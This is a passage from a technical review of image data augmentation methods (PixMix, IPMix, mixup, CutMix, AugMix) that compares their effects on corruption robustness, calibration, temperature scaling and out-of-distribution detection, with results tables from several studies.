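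On ImageNet, PixMix lowered a ResNet-50's mCE from 78.2 to 65.8 and its clean error from 23.9% to 22.6%. It also roughly halved the calibration error on ImageNet-C, from 12.0% to 6.3%. The error on the artistic renditions in ImageNet-R fell from 63.8% to 60.1%. Training on images repainted in artistic styles reduced that error further, to 58.5%, but raised the clean error to 25.4%.

Hendrycks and colleagues call PixMix the first method to improve substantially on ordinary training in every measure. The claim depends on the word "substantially", because their own tables show that AugMix also beat ordinary training on all five properties on CIFAR-100, and that both AugMix and AutoAugment did so on every measure reported for ImageNet. AugMix fell short only on CIFAR-10, where its detection AUROC was 89.2%, against 91.9% for ordinary training. PixMix's gains were larger, especially in calibration.

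The comparison also puts AugMix at a disadvantage, because Hendrycks and colleagues left out its consistency loss to save memory. In AugMix's own tests, that loss lowered a Wide ResNet's error on CIFAR-100-C by 3.9 points, which is most of PixMix's 4.9-point lead in the table. Huang, Bao and colleagues (2023) reran both methods on the same network design in *IPMix*, a paper on a successor to PixMix. PixMix's error was 2.2 points lower on CIFAR-100-C (31.1% against 33.3%) but only half a point lower on CIFAR-10-C (9.5% against 10.0%).

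PixMix's accuracy gain under attack has little practical value. Even against a weak attack, PixMix raised the network's accuracy only from 3.2% to 7.1%. On ImageNet, the same attack reduced every tested network's accuracy to zero.

### Which pictures help

Hendrycks and colleagues chose fractals for their structural complexity, which they distinguish from noise. Random noise is complex in that describing it requires listing every pixel value, but it has no contours or shapes. A fractal has contours that curve, branch and meet at many scales. The researchers argue that earlier augmentation methods make images different or noisier but add little new structure.

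They did not measure the structural complexity of their pictures, so their argument depends on which pictures work best. The table gives CIFAR-100 results for several mixing sets. FractalDB contains black-and-white fractals generated from a formula. Dead Leaves pictures consist of overlapping squares. The first row gives results for blending each photograph only with edited copies of itself.

| Mixing set | Clean error | Error on CIFAR-100-C | Error under attack | Calibration error | Detection AUROC |
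|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 34.1% | 96.7% | 15.5% | 86.5% |
| Dead Leaves | 21.3% | 36.2% | 94.1% | 15.8% | 81.8% |
| FractalDB | 20.3% | 33.9% | 98.2% | 12.0% | 82.5% |
| 300,000 random web images | 19.6% | 34.5% | 94.7% | 12.9% | 86.2% |
| Fractals from DeviantArt | 20.3% | 32.3% | 95.5% | 8.7% | 88.9% |
| Feature visualizations | 21.5% | 30.3% | 91.5% | 9.9% | 88.1% |
| Fractals and visualizations | 20.3% | 30.5% | 92.9% | 8.1% | 89.3% |

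Most of PixMix's robustness to corruption comes from blending photographs with edited copies of themselves, which lowers the error from 50.0% to 34.1%. Adding fractals and visualizations lowers it by another 3.6 points, less than a fifth of the total gain. These outside pictures account for about a third of the improvement in calibration and nearly all of the small gain in robustness against adversarial attacks.

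A large collection of real photographs seems unnecessary for this kind of training. The 300,000 web images gave the lowest error on clean images, but they did slightly worse on corrupted images and in detection than using no outside pictures. Fractals and visualizations did better on corrupted images, in detection and in calibration.

Feature visualizations depend indirectly on photographs because the networks that produce them were trained on ImageNet, so the visualizations might pass on knowledge from those networks. Hendrycks and colleagues tested this on ImageNet with visualizations taken only from a ResNet trained on the same data as the classifier. The mCE was 64.3, slightly better than with the full mixing set, so knowledge from other networks does not explain the ImageNet result. The test does not rule out a transfer from ImageNet to a CIFAR-100 classifier, which has far fewer training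 images. The DeviantArt fractals avoid this problem and work nearly as well.

The comparison only partly supports the structural explanation. Dead Leaves, which consists of simple squares, gave worse results on corrupted images than using no outside pictures. But FractalDB, though made of fractals, was hardly better than no outside pictures on corrupted images and was worse in detection. Hendrycks and colleagues note that their own fractals are in colour and that people designed and selected them to be visually interesting. Any of these differences could matter, and the experiment does not separate them.

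### Pictures made by formula

FractalDB was originally made for pretraining. A network first learns to classify the synthetic pictures, using labels derived from their formulas, and then trains on photographs. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which pretraining on a large version of FractalDB matched pretraining on ImageNet-1K.

Pictures that are good for pretraining are not necessarily good for blending. In *MoireDB*, Matsuo, Hayamizu and colleagues (2025) tested VisualAtom, which they describe as the most effective formula-generated collection for pretraining, as a mixing set for PixMix. The error on CIFAR-100-C was 33.4%, close to the result without outside pictures. Under attack, the error was 98.5%, worse than with ordinary training.

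Matsuo and colleagues wanted to replace PixMix's pictures because copyright protects some of the DeviantArt fractals and feature visualizations take a lot of computation to produce. Their program draws up to three sets of concentric circles, with random centres and spacing, on top of one another. Where the sets overlap, they produce wavy interference fringes known as moiré patterns. The researchers generated 14,230 of these pictures, the same number as PixMix's fractals.

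The moiré pictures gave an error of 9.4% on CIFAR-10-C and 30.9% on CIFAR-100-C, about the same as PixMix's usual mixing set (9.5% and 30.5%). Their error was much lower than that of fractals on glass blur (39.8% versus 60.4%) but higher on JPEG compression (41.5% versus 36.7%). A developer can therefore get PixMix's robustness to corruption without photographs or downloaded art. Matsuo and colleagues did not measure calibration or detection, so it is unknown whether the same is true of them.

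### Unfamiliar corruptions and unknown objects

PixMix also did well on ImageNet-C-bar, a set of corruptions that Mintun and colleagues chose to be unlike those in ImageNet-C. It cut a ResNet-50's error from 61.0% to 44.3%, while AugMix without its consistency loss cut it only to 56.5%. However, about 60% of PixMix's gain comes from three of the ten corruptions: plasma noise, concentric waves and single-frequency waves. These may resemble the pictures PixMix mixes in, since plasma noise looks like a fractal and visualizations of early layers often show stripes and ripples. On the other seven corruptions, PixMix still cut the average error from about 52% to 43%, compared with 48% for AugMix.

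The detection results have a similar weakness. Three of the seven sets of unknown images in the main tests contain computer-generated noise or blobs, and a fourth contains textures. Hendrycks and colleagues report each test set separately only for a classifier of 365 kinds of scene. For that classifier, PixMix raised the average AUROC on noise and blobs from about 54% to 100%. On the other four sets, which contain textures, house numbers, ImageNet photographs and unfamiliar scenes, PixMix raised it only from about 72% to 78%, while Outlier Exposure reached 85%. The overall averages are closer, at 87.6% for PixMix and 89.2% for Outlier Exposure, because they include the noise and blobs.

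Later tests of PixMix also gave mixed results. In *OpenOOD*, which Hendrycks co-authored, PixMix distinguished CIFAR-10 images from similar unknown ones better than any other method, with an AUROC of 93.1%. On ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues found that PixMix had almost no benefit when they used the classifier's confidence for detection. The AUROC rose from 76.0% to 76.9% on difficult unknown images and from 85.2% to 85.6% on easier ones. With ASH, a stronger detector that trims the network's internal activity, PixMix lowered the AUROC on the easier images from 95.7% to 92.2%.

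In 2026, Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 networks, including one trained with PixMix. Across these networks, how well a detector worked depended heavily on the training method. A developer who adopts PixMix therefore cannot assume that a detector tuned on ordinary networks will work as well.

### IPMix and more selective blending

PixMix usually blends a picture over the whole image. IPMix also blends fractals into patches, an idea related to CutMix, which pastes a piece of one photograph into another and mixes their labels. Huang and colleagues argue that mixed labels can mislead a network. If CutMix pastes background from a cat photograph into a picture of a dog, the label becomes partly "cat" although no cat is visible. When mixup overlays a handwritten 1 and a 5, the result can look like an 8. IPMix avoids both problems because the photograph keeps its own label and the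 pictures mixed into it have none, as in PixMix.

The program builds three versions of each photograph. For each version, it randomly either applies ordinary edits or blends in fractals and edited copies of the photograph, up to three times. The blending can cover a small square, a long thin strip or the whole image. The program can combine two pictures by adding them, multiplying them, or taking some pixels from one and the rest from the other. It then averages the three versions with random weights and blends the result with the original, as AugMix does.

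| Average over four networks | Ordinary | AugMix | PixMix | IPMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean error on CIFAR-100 | 21.1% | 20.8% | 20.1% | 19.2% |
| Error on CIFAR-100-C | 50.0% | 33.4% | 30.3% | 28.3% |

On ImageNet, IPMix had an mCE of 63.0, compared with 65.4 for PixMix. Its lead almost disappears on the C-bar test sets, whose corruptions are dissimilar to those in the standard tests. IPMix was 0.7 points better than PixMix on the C-bar version of CIFAR-100 and 0.8 points worse on ImageNet-C-bar. Huang and colleagues write that their edits do not overlap with the corruptions in ImageNet-C, but they list brightness among them, which is one of the 15 corruptions. Such overlap may explain part of IPMix's lead on the standard tests.

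The choice of pictures makes little difference in IPMix. Across six mixing sets, the error on CIFAR-100-C stayed between 28.4% and 29.2%, and even Dead Leaves, which did poorly in PixMix, gave 29.1%. Leaving out the ordinary edits raised the error from 28.6% to 34%. Variety in how the program edits and blends an image therefore seems to matter more than the structural complexity of the pictures it blends in. Huang and colleagues found that PixMix and IPMix each lengthen training by only about 15%.

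These results are for convolutional networks. When Huang and colleagues trained a small vision transformer from scratch on CIFAR-100, PixMix raised the error on clean images from 40.1% to 48.7% and lowered the error on corrupted images by only two points. On CIFAR-10, it made both worse. AugMix and IPMix improved both on CIFAR-100, so the problem is not augmentation in general. The experiment used only one network, and the researchers say vision transformers need more testing.

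Recent work mostly criticizes PixMix and IPMix for adding patterns regardless of what the image shows. *InstructMixup* (2026) extends this criticism to DiffuseMix, which combines a photograph with an AI-generated version of it and then overlays a fractal. *S²-FracMix* (Islam, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) restricts the fractals to the most conspicuous parts of an image. It selects patches there, blends in a fractal at 20% strength, rotates the conspicuous part of each patch and blurs the rest. It then enlarges the patches and blends them with the original photograph.

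Islam and colleagues report better results than PixMix on all five properties, including an error of 27.8% on corrupted images, compared with 30.5%. But their PixMix figures are identical to those from 2021, so they did not retest the method. Their training also uses Gaussian blur, which resembles some of the test corruptions and was deliberately left out of AugMix. They compared fractal placements directly only for accuracy on a set of car photographs, which was 92.8% with fractals restricted to conspicuous areas and 92.3% with fractals spread over the whole image.

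Islam and colleagues also fine-tuned pretrained networks, which is closer to current practice, and measured their accuracy on clean images. Their method raised the accuracy of a ResNet-50 from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, from 80.0% to 82.5% on bird species. It raised the accuracy of DINOv2, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, only from 88.6% to 89.0%, no better than mixup did. They suggest that DINOv2's pretraining had already made it insensitive to many of the changes augmentation introduces.

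## How augmentation changes the reliability of stated confidence

AugMix and PixMix brought confidence closer to accuracy without changing the labels. Mixup and CutMix blend the labels as well as the images, which directly affects the network's confidence. Whether this improves calibration depends on the test images and on what the developer does after training.

### Why ordinary training produces overconfidence

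Ordinary training minimizes the cross-entropy loss, which for a picture of a dog is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to "dog".

loss = −ln p(correct class)

The logits 4, 2 and 1 for dog, cat and horse give "dog" a probability of 84% and a loss of 0.17. If further training doubles the logits to 8, 4 and 2, the probability rises to 98% and the loss falls to 0.02. The prediction is "dog" both times, so the network is no more accurate. The loss reaches zero only at a probability of 100%, which no finite logits can produce, so scaling up the logits always lowers it further.

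Once a network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by becoming more confident. It also becomes more confident in its mistakes on new images. Thulasidasan, Chennupati and colleagues (2019), in *On Mixup Training*, followed a convolutional network through training on CIFAR-100. Its accuracy on held-out images levelled off while its confidence continued to rise. Guo and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a 110-layer ResNet. Late in training, its cross-entropy on test images got worse while its classification error fell from 29% to 27%. Stopping earlier would have given better probabilities but more misclassified images.

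Guo and colleagues also found that calibration error grew with a network's depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Larger networks fit their training images more easily, so they reach the stage where further training can only raise their confidence. The researchers caution that these associations do not prove causation.

### Soft targets and harder images

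Mixup blends two training images and their labels in the same proportions.

blended image = λ · image₁ + (1 − λ) · image₂

blended label = λ · label₁ + (1 − λ) · label₂

If mixup blends a dog image and a cat image with λ = 0.7, the target is 70% dog and 30% cat. The loss is −0.7 · ln p(dog) − 0.3 · ln p(cat), which is lowest, at 0.61, when the network predicts exactly 70% and 30%. A prediction of 99% dog and 1% cat has a loss of 1.39, so beyond a certain point larger logits increase the loss. CutMix gives the same target to a dog image with 30% of its area covered by a patch from a cat image.

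The program draws the blending proportion λ from a Beta distribution with parameter α. When α is small, most blends consist almost entirely of one image. When α is 1, every proportion is equally likely, and the larger share averages 75%.

Label smoothing softens the target without changing the image. It takes a fraction ε of the probability from the correct class and spreads it evenly over all C classes.

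smoothed label = (1 − ε) · label + ε / C

With ε = 0.1 and ten classes, the correct class has a target of 0.9 + 0.01 = 0.91 and each of the others has a target of 0.01. The loss is lowest when the network is 91% confident in the correct class, however clear the image is.

Label-preserving edits make a dog harder to recognize but leave the training target at 100% dog. Because the edits are random, the network rarely sees exactly the same picture twice and takes longer to learn to classify every training image correctly. The edits also improve accuracy on corrupted images, bringing it closer to the network's overly high confidence. AugMix's consistency loss may also lower confidence on the original image, since the predictions for its edited copies can be less certain.

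Mixup both varies the images and softens the labels, so either could explain an improvement in calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues tested this by blending images as usual but giving each blend only the label of the image with the larger share. On several datasets and networks, this had none of the calibration benefit of full mixup. Mixup therefore needs the soft labels to improve the calibration of confidence that hasn't been corrected afterward.

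### Mixup on clean, corrupted and redrawn images

In early tests of mixup on four small image datasets and ImageNet, Thulasidasan and colleagues generally found lower calibration error than with ordinary training. Networks trained with mixup also stayed well calibrated when trained for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training set) instead of the usual 200.

Mixup's effect on calibration depended on its strength, α. A ResNet-18 with ordinary training had an expected calibration error of 2.3% on CIFAR-10. Mixup lowered it to 1.9% with α = 0.4 but raised it to 10% with α = 1, because the network became underconfident. On CIFAR-100, the error was 4.9% with ordinary training, 3.5% with α = 0.5 and 9.1% with α = 1. Accuracy hardly differed between the two strengths, so a developer who tunes α for accuracy alone could easily choose a value that gives poor calibration.

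Calibration differs when images are corrupted. The table combines results from the AugMix and PixMix papers, which both use the RMS calibration error. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over four network designs, and the ImageNet figures are for a ResNet-50.

| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7% | 23.0% | 5.6% | 12.0% | 19.7% |
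| Mixup | 13.9% | 11.4% | 5.8% | 7.3% | 44.6% |
| CutMix | 4.2% | 19.6% | 6.2% | 9.1% | 43.5% |
| AugMix | 3.6% | 8.5% | 4.5% | 9.2% | 13.2% |

On CIFAR-10, mixup more than doubled the calibration error on clean images and halved it on corrupted ones, probably because it lowers confidence on both. An ordinary network is far too confident on corrupted images, so a large reduction helps, but the same reduction makes it underconfident on clean images, where it is nearly always right.

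AugMix improved calibration on both clean and corrupted images. On ImageNet-C, Hendrycks and colleagues found that combining AugMix with an ensemble (several networks whose predictions are averaged) kept the calibration error almost steady as the corruptions became more severe, even though the networks made more mistakes. The consistency loss cannot explain all of AugMix's benefit, because the ImageNet figures in the table come from a version without it.

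The ImageNet-R column shows that good calibration under one kind of shift does not guarantee it under another. Mixup lowered the calibration error on corrupted images from 12.0% to 7.3%, but raised it from 19.7% to 44.6% on paintings, toys and other renditions. The share of wrong answers on the renditions barely changed (62.3% compared with 63.8%), so the confidence must have changed. Hendrycks and colleagues do not explain the increase, and RMS error does not distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. CutMix raised the error by almost the same amount, while every method in that comparison that kept the original labels reduced it, to between 11.0% and 16.2%. This suggests that the mixed labels caused the increase, though the experiment did not isolate their effect.

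### Temperature scaling and what it reveals about mixup

A developer can also correct confidence after training. Temperature scaling divides every logit by one number, the temperature T, before the softmax.

p = softmax(z / T)

With a temperature of T = 2, the logits 4, 2 and 1 become 2, 1 and 0.5, and the confidence in "dog" falls from 84% to 63%. A temperature below 1 raises confidence. The order of the logits stays the same, so predictions and accuracy do not change. The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest cross-entropy on a held-out set of labelled images. Guo and colleagues found this simple correction surprisingly effective on most datasets, but they assumed that the held-out images and the test images come from the same source.

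Temperature scaling takes little compute, so calibration after scaling is often what matters in practice. *On the Pitfall of Mixup for Uncertainty Calibration* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared mixup with ordinary training before and after scaling, using four sizes of ResNet, four datasets and three values of α, for a total of 48 comparisons. Mixup had lower calibration error in about 60% of them before scaling, but higher error in about 82% after scaling.

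Mixup can improve calibration before temperature scaling but worsen it afterward, as a 152-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100 shows. With ordinary training, the network's expected calibration error was 11.7% before temperature scaling and 2.4% after. With mixup at α = 1, it was 7.6% before and 3.5% after. Mixup still did worse when the temperature was tuned on the test images, so a badly chosen temperature does not explain the result.

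The differences after scaling were usually small, often a few tenths of a percentage point, and there were exceptions. With α = 0.1, mixup gave better results after scaling for all four networks on CIFAR-100.

Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to the soft labels. They show mathematically that mixup is equivalent to shrinking all images and labels towards their averages and adding random variation. With ten equally common classes and α = 1, the shrinking alone lowers the target for the correct class from 100% to 77.5%, much as strong label smoothing would.

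They then trained networks with only parts of mixup. Compared with ordinary training on CIFAR-100, blending only the labels raised the calibration error after temperature scaling by an average of 1.6 percentage points, while blending only the images lowered it by 0.5 points. The researchers conclude that penalizing confidence during training leaves less room to improve calibration afterwards. This may be because a single temperature rescales all the logits together, so it cannot restore differences between easy and hard images that training has reduced.

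This result fits the earlier finding that blending images alone did not help calibration. Thulasidasan and colleagues measured raw confidence, which soft labels lower directly, whereas Wang and colleagues measured confidence after a correction that can lower it by itself.

*Beyond One-Hot Labels* (2025) argues instead that pixel blends look so unlike real photographs that what a network learns from them about confidence does not carry over to real photographs. It proposes blending the meaning of two images while keeping objects whole. The experiments by Wang and colleagues, however, suggest that unrealistic images are not the main problem, at least after temperature scaling, since blended images with ordinary labels gave good calibration.

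However, blending only the images and keeping the ordinary labels raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by just 0.2 points, compared with an average of 3.6 points for full mixup with α = 1. To keep the larger gain, Wang and colleagues blend the same two images twice in different proportions. If the network's outputs blend in the same proportions as the images, the two results give a pair of equations that can be solved for the output belonging to each image. The method then trains those outputs on the original, unmixed labels. The best version raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 3.4 points and, after scaling, lowered the calibration error by 0.5 points.

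Earlier papers had disagreed about whether mixup improves calibration. *On Calibration of Mixup Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) found that it made calibration worse in some cases. Wang and colleagues attributed this to different choices of α and the absence of any later correction. In *When and How Mixup Improves Calibration*, Zhang et al. (2022) proved that mixup improves calibration in certain statistical models with high-dimensional data, and that the benefit grows with the size of the model. Wang and colleagues found the opposite trend after temperature scaling, with mixup doing worse on their larger networks. Larger networks tend to be more overconfident without mixup, which may be why they gain more from it before scaling.

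Temperature scaling can also fall short when classes overlap, so that the same image could reasonably have either of two labels. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) proves that the more the classes overlap, the worse temperature scaling works after ordinary training. With many classes, it eventually does no better than random. A modified form of mixup can still give reasonably good calibration. In experiments that created overlap by making some labels wrong, mixup clearly beat ordinary training. Most images in the standard collections have one clear label, so the results of Wang and colleagues may not apply to tasks where experts often disagree, such as some medical diagnoses.

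Comparisons of raw calibration error are thus a poor guide for a developer who plans to rescale the confidence. *Tailoring Mixup to Data for Calibration* (2023) also notes that temperature scaling can change the ranking of methods. The AugMix and PixMix figures in the table above are all raw, so they do not show which method would be best calibrated after temperature scaling.

### Ensembles of networks trained with mixup

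Averaging the predictions of several networks usually improves both accuracy and calibration. The ensemble's confidence can never exceed the average confidence of its members, and it is lower whenever they disagree. Suppose one network predicts 90% dog and 10% cat, and another predicts 40% dog and 60% cat. Their confidences are 90% and 60%, which average 75%, but the ensemble predicts "dog" with 65% confidence.

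Averaging the members' predictions lowers an ensemble's confidence, which is useful when the members are overconfident. If mixup has already removed their overconfidence, averaging makes the ensemble underconfident. Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020), in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation Can Harm Your Calibration*, found this with three kinds of ensemble: four separately trained networks, four networks that share most of their weights, and a single network run 20 times with random parts switched off. Mixup made all three more accurate but worse calibrated on clean CIFAR images. Strong label smoothing also harmed the calibration of ensembles, which suggests that soft labels in general cause the problem.

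As a remedy, Wen and colleagues switch mixup on or off separately for each class. After each epoch, the program compares the network's accuracy and confidence for each class on held-out images. If accuracy is higher than confidence, the network is underconfident about that class, and the program switches mixup off for that class during the next epoch. Otherwise, mixup stays on. On CIFAR-10, mixup was on in more than 80% of epochs for cats and dogs, which are hard to tell apart, but in less than 10% for cars and ships.

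The table shows the expected calibration error of Wide ResNet ensembles on CIFAR-100, without temperature scaling.

| Training | Shared weights, clean | Shared weights, corrupted | Separate networks, clean | Separate networks, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2.8% | 19.1% | 2.1% | 13.8% |
| Mixup | 9.7% | 8.8% | 9.4% | 8.9% |
| Class-adjusted mixup | 2.3% | 8.9% | 5.2% | 8.6% |
| AugMix | 3.0% | 7.1% | 5.1% | 6.7% |

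For networks with shared weights, the class-adjusted version removed the harm on clean images and kept the benefit on corrupted ones. Its accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 83.1% for mixup and 81.9% for ordinary training. For separately trained networks, it only partly removed the harm, and calibration error on clean images was still more than twice that of ordinary training. Wen and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a complete solution to later work.

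They also argue that AugMix combines well with ensembles because it does not soften the labels. Their results mostly support this. On CIFAR-10, adding AugMix to an ensemble of separately trained networks lowered the calibration error on clean images from 0.8% to 0.6%, while mixup raised it to 6.2%. On CIFAR-100, however, AugMix raised the ensemble's error from 2.1% to 5.1%, so augmentation can worsen an ensemble's calibration even when it does not soften the labels.

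The effect was much smaller on ImageNet. For a ResNet-50 ensemble with shared weights, the calibration error was 2.0% with ordinary training, 2.1% with mixup and 1.5% with the class-adjusted version. The risk for bigger datasets may therefore be lower than the large increases on the CIFAR sets suggest. Temperature scaling further lowered the error of the class-adjusted ensembles on clean CIFAR images, but not on corrupted ones.

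### Calibration when the real world changes

Most of these experiments used artificial corruptions. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) instead tested natural changes in eight classification tasks, including mammograms from different scanners, tissue samples that hospitals had stained differently, wildlife photographs from new places, and drawings in place of photographs. They trained 420 networks, some from scratch and some by fine-tuning foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. They tested label smoothing and other ways of discouraging high confidence, but not mixup.

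One of these is entropy regularization, which lowers the loss when a prediction is more spread out.

loss = cross-entropy − α · H(p), where H(p) = −Σₖ pₖ · ln pₖ

The entropy H is zero when the network gives one class 100% probability, and highest when all classes have equal probability. Here, α sets the strength of the effect and is unrelated to the α in mixup. Roschewitz and colleagues used α = 0.1, and ε = 0.05 for label smoothing, in all eight tasks, because a developer cannot tune these values on shifted images that do not exist yet.

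Without correction after training, combining entropy regularization with label smoothing gave the lowest expected calibration error on shifted images in seven of the eight tasks for networks trained from scratch. The combination halved the error compared with plain cross-entropy on two tasks with ordinary photographs. Neither technique was as consistent alone. For fine-tuned foundation models, the combination was best in six of the eight tasks, though it often worsened calibration on unshifted images.

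No special loss consistently beat plain cross-entropy after a post-training correction. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' conclusion that softening the target adds little when the developer rescales the confidence later.

Adding a few unrelated pictures to the held-out images used to choose the temperature did help. Roschewitz and colleagues added photographs of textures, about one for every ten ordinary images, and gave each a target with equal probabilities for all classes. High confidence on a texture then counts as an error, which favours a higher temperature. This method leaves the network unchanged, whereas Outlier Exposure uses such pictures during training.

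For single networks, using the textures improved calibration on shifted images in all eight tasks, even for medical scans, which look nothing like the textures. Ordinary temperature scaling with textures did at least as well as a more complex method designed for distribution shift, which sets a separate temperature for each image. That method's advantage seems to come mainly from the unrelated pictures it also uses.

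In five of the eight tasks, methods that reduced calibration error on shifted images tended to increase it on unshifted ones, sometimes substantially. The same temperature is applied to both kinds of image. If a network is 95% accurate on familiar images and 70% accurate on images from a new scanner, a temperature that lowers its average confidence to 80% improves calibration on the new scanner's images but worsens it on the familiar ones. A developer therefore has to decide how much shift to expect when choosing the temperature.

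On both shifted and unshifted images, fine-tuned foundation models were better calibrated than networks trained from scratch, whichever correction the researchers used. A further test showed that this was due to pretraining, not the models' larger size. Foundation models still benefited from later correction using temperature scaling with textures.

Ensembles improved calibration further, but the advice about textures reverses for them, because adding textures often made their calibration worse on shifted images and even more so on unshifted ones. Averaging already lowers confidence, so the textures may push it too low, as mixup does in the experiments by Wen and colleagues. Scaling each network before averaging gave better calibration on shifted images, while scaling the finished ensemble was often better on unshifted ones. Ensembles of fine-tuned foundation models, with ordinary temperature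 scaling applied to each member before averaging, had the best calibration overall.

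## How augmentation changes the detection of unknown objects

Calibration error describes confidence on images of known classes, so a classifier for dogs, cats and horses may be well calibrated on all three and still call a fox a dog with 95% confidence. To detect unknown objects, developers usually attach a detector to the trained classifier. How well the detector works depends partly on how they trained the classifier. AugMix tends to improve detection, while label smoothing and CutMix, which soften the training labels, can make it much worse.

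### Detectors that need no retraining

A post-hoc detector computes a score from values the trained network already produces and flags an image as unknown if the score is below a cut-off. The simplest score is the maximum probability, which is the classifier's confidence. Other detectors use the logits z or the features f, which are the last hidden layer's values that the final layer uses to calculate the logits.

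maximum logit = maxₖ zₖ

energy score = ln Σₖ exp(zₖ)

nearest-neighbour score = −‖f − f*‖

Here f* stands for the features of a nearby training image, such as the 50th nearest. For all of these scores, a higher value means a more familiar image.

The logits 4, 2 and 1 give a maximum probability of 84%, and so do −1, −3 and −4. The maximum logits are 4 and −1, and the energy scores are 4.17 and −0.83, so either score can separate two images that have the same maximum probability. The energy score equals the maximum logit minus the natural logarithm of the maximum probability, so it is close to the maximum logit when the classifier is confident and further above it when the classifier is unsure.

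Computing the maximum probability or maximum logit adds almost nothing to the running time. The nearest-neighbour detector has to store features of the training images, which takes memory and, as Zhang and colleagues warn, makes it vulnerable to privacy attacks.

### Two findings that seem to conflict

In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues tested ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet with several kinds of augmentation. The table gives the AUROC for two detectors: the network's maximum predicted probability, and ASH, which trims the network's internal activations. The hard unknown images come from SSB-hard and NINCO, and the easy ones from three other collections, including iNaturalist's species photographs. RegMixup is a variant of mixup that trains on both unblended and blended images.

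| Training | Accuracy | Max. probability, hard | Max. probability, easy | ASH, hard | ASH, easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.2% | 76.0% | 85.2% | 78.2% | 95.7% |
| AugMix | 77.6% | 77.5% | 86.7% | 82.2% | 96.1% |
| RandAugment | 76.9% | 76.6% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 95.0% |
| Artistic styles | 74.7% | 75.8% | 85.7% | 78.2% | 94.9% |
| DeepAugment | 76.8% | 76.7% | 86.3% | 79.1% | 93.9% |
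| RegMixup | 76.7% | 77.0% | 86.3% | 78.5% | 95.4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps detection, especially together with a strong detector. The AugMix results support this in every column, but the evidence for the other methods is weaker. RandAugment helped mainly on hard images, and training on artistic styles made little difference. On a subset of 200 ImageNet categories, training on artistic styles lowered the AUROC of the maximum probability on hard images from 83.3% to 81.0%, and RandAugment left it almost unchanged.

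The researchers suggest that varied training images teach a network to rely on features of the category, such as the shape of a dog, rather than incidental patterns that an unknown image might share. They did not test this explanation.

They also ran a harder test, called full-spectrum detection, in which corrupted and restyled pictures of known classes count as known, so a detector is penalized if it flags a dog photographed in fog as unknown. For most detectors, the AUROC on hard unknown images fell by more than ten points. AugMix helped here too. With SHE, a detector that compares an image's features with patterns stored from the training data, it raised the AUROC from 61.2% to 69.7% on hard unknown images but left it at about 83% on easy ones.

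Xiong, Xu and Yao (2025), in *Diagnosing Pretrained Models for Out-of-distribution Detection*, report an apparently opposite result. They studied torchvision, a widely used library that offers two versions of many trained networks. The newer recipe trains for longer and adds label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and other changes. It raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet from 76.2% to 80.9%, but the AUROC of the maximum logit fell from 83.0% to 72.8%. For a wider ResNet, the AUROC fell further, from 83.9% to 67.4%.

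The two studies tested different kinds of augmentation. Every method in the table above except RegMixup keeps the original label, whereas the newer torchvision recipe softens labels in three ways. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of the damage to the softened labels.

### How soft labels shrink the gap

At each training step, the correct class's logit rises in proportion to the difference between its target and its predicted probability. If the network gives "dog" 84% and the target is 100%, the difference is 16 points. Lowering the target to 91% with label smoothing reduces the difference to 7 points, and once the prediction passes 91%, training lowers the logit. Xiong and colleagues show mathematically that label smoothing and mixup both reduce how strongly training raises the largest logit.

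Detection gets worse when the largest logits of known images shrink by a larger fraction than those of unknown images. Halving every image's largest logit would not change AUROC, which depends only on how the images rank.

Suppose the largest logit is 10 for a dog, a known class, and 7 for a fox, an unknown class. Soft labels reduce the dog's logit by 40%, to 6, and the fox's by 20%, to 5.6, so the gap shrinks from 3 to 0.4. The fox still ranks below this dog, but a less typical dog whose logit fell from 9 to 5.4 would rank below the fox, and the detector would score that dog as more unusual.

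Xiong and colleagues prove that AUROC cannot improve under these conditions if the logits of known images start out positive. The loss in AUROC grows with the following quantity, where r is the fraction by which the largest logit falls.

(r_known − r_unknown) / (1 − r_unknown)

In the example, this is (0.4 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.25. The effect on the ranking is the same as leaving the fox's logit at 7 and lowering the dog's by a quarter, to 7.5.

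Measurements show that known images lose the larger fraction, but the proof does not explain why. In networks trained on 200 ImageNet categories, label smoothing and the mixup–CutMix combination lowered the largest logit more on known images than on unknown ones, while two edits that do not change the label barely affected the largest logit. This is probably because the soft targets act directly on known images, whereas the network never trains on unknown ones.

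Krumpl and colleagues found the same overlap in ResNet-50 networks, using ImageNet photographs as known images and iNaturalist photographs as unknown. A maximum-logit threshold that detects 95% of the unknown images also wrongly flags 31% of the known ones after ordinary training, 58% after mixup, 71% after CutMix and 78% after the newer torchvision recipe.

### Testing one change at a time

To find out which parts of the recipe matter, Xiong and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on the 200 categories with the older recipe and added one change at a time. Random erasing blanks out part of an image, and TrivialAugment applies one random edit. Xiong and colleagues repeated each run three times. The AUROC figures here are averages over hard and easy unknown images.

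| Training | Accuracy | AUROC, maximum logit | AUROC, nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older recipe | 86.4% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| + random erasing | 86.5% | 86.8% | 85.8% |
| + TrivialAugment | 87.0% | 86.8% | 85.7% |
| + longer training | 87.0% | 87.0% | 86.5% |
| + label smoothing | 86.9% | 84.0% | 86.3% |
| + mixup | 87.1% | 86.5% | 86.1% |
| + CutMix | 86.3% | 82.5% | 85.2% |
| Full newer recipe | 88.1% | 82.0% | 86.6% |

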